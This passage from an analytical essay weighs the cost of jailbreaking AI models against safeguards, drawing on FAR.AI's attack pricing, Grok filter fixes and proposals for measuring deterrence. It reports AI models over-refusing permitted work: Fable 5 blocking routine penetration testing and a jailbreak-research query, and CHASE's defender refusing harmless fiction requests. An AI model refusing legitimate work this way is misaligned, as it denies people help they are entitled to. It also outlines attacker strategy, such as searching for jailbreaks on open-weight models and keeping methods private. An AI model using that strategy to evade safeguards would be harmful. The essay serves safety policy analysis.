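Attackers risk getting caught as well as losing money. Someone who gives 333 attacks eight attempts each will send almost 2,700 requests for help with weapons or hacking. If the developer closes each account after 20 of these requests, the attacker will need more than 130 accounts, and each new one is another chance to get caught. FAR.AI's prices leave this out, so they may understate how hard it is to attack a closely monitored service. An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on an open-weight model would avoid most of this risk, but would still have to use the jailbreak on the real system.

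Sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for developers to block. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks for their test because they expected companies to have blocked the exact versions that were widely shared. Criminals who want a method to keep working therefore have a reason not to share it. This protection depends on the developer paying attention, as DeepSeek's failure to block an old public jailbreak shows.

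The weakest-model problem looks fixable for closed models. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a defence already in use at another company, and it has published a minimum standard based on those defences. Governments could require that standard for any model they buy. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI eliminated the universal biology jailbreaks that the hand-built attacks had found, so one release can be enough to fix a weakness. But the number of jailbreaks in the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. The standard is also voluntary, so a company that doesn't want to spend the money can ignore it.

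Even a few months of scarcity can help if defenders use the time. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that there was limited time to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Software companies can find and patch many flaws in five months. Preparing for a new biological threat usually takes much longer, so the same delay helps less there.

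Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences of this kind until recently. The Cognitive Revolution presents newer developments, such as reasoning models, as part of the reason that changed. Gleave's organisation breaks safeguards professionally and has no obvious reason to overstate their strength, though this change of view proves nothing by itself.

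### What ordinary users pay

Developers make attacks more expensive partly by refusing more requests, and most of the people they refuse are harmless. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they answer harmless ones.

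Security workers are affected the most. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 block exploit development, security assessments of industrial equipment, and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that these tasks are routine work for security professionals, and says it will block them until it can better limit access to people it trusts. These blocks are separate from the safety margin. Resilient Cyber reports that a request for recent research on jailbreaks was enough to set off Fable 5's classifiers, and the system switched to Opus 4.8.

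Rules like these do the most harm to people who obey them. A criminal can switch to an open-weight model, while a hospital's security team may have a contract with one supplier and a policy against using anything else. Training, like filters, can also deny help to legitimate users. CHASE's defender, for example, refused most of the harmless requests that involved fiction or figures of speech.

Whether a filter is worth using depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Say one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it will stop 95 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 526 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If each mistaken block wastes $2 of a user's time, the cost is about $1,050 per dangerous request stopped. That is very cheap if the request would have led to a chemical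 attack. But if nine out of ten blocked attackers then get the same help from less protected models, the cost per attacker stopped rises to about $10,500.

### Evidence that higher costs prevent harm

None of these prices is evidence that anyone gave up an attack. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

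Developers could start by counting, in their own logs, the people who ask for dangerous help, are refused and stop. One company can't tell whether those people gave up or went to a competitor, but several could find out by pooling their records through a trusted third party. If making attacks harder deters people, attempts to misuse Grok for biology should have fallen relative to attempts in chemistry after SpaceXAI improved Grok's biology filter, and biology attempts at other companies should not have risen by the same amount.

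Computer security also has a precedent for linking the difficulty of attacks to their real-world use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days, and researchers can check its estimates against what happens. With a similar record for jailbreaks, they could test whether difficult ones turn up less often in crimes than easy ones of equal severity. Investigators would have to report which model an attacker used, how long the jailbreak took and what else the attacker had tried.

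Biological and chemical attacks are too rare for this approach. Researchers would instead have to run trials in which beginners attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills. Some would get a frontier model with its safeguards removed, some the best open-weight model, and some only a search engine. If the first group did no better than the second, making the frontier model harder to jailbreak would do little to prevent that kind of harm.
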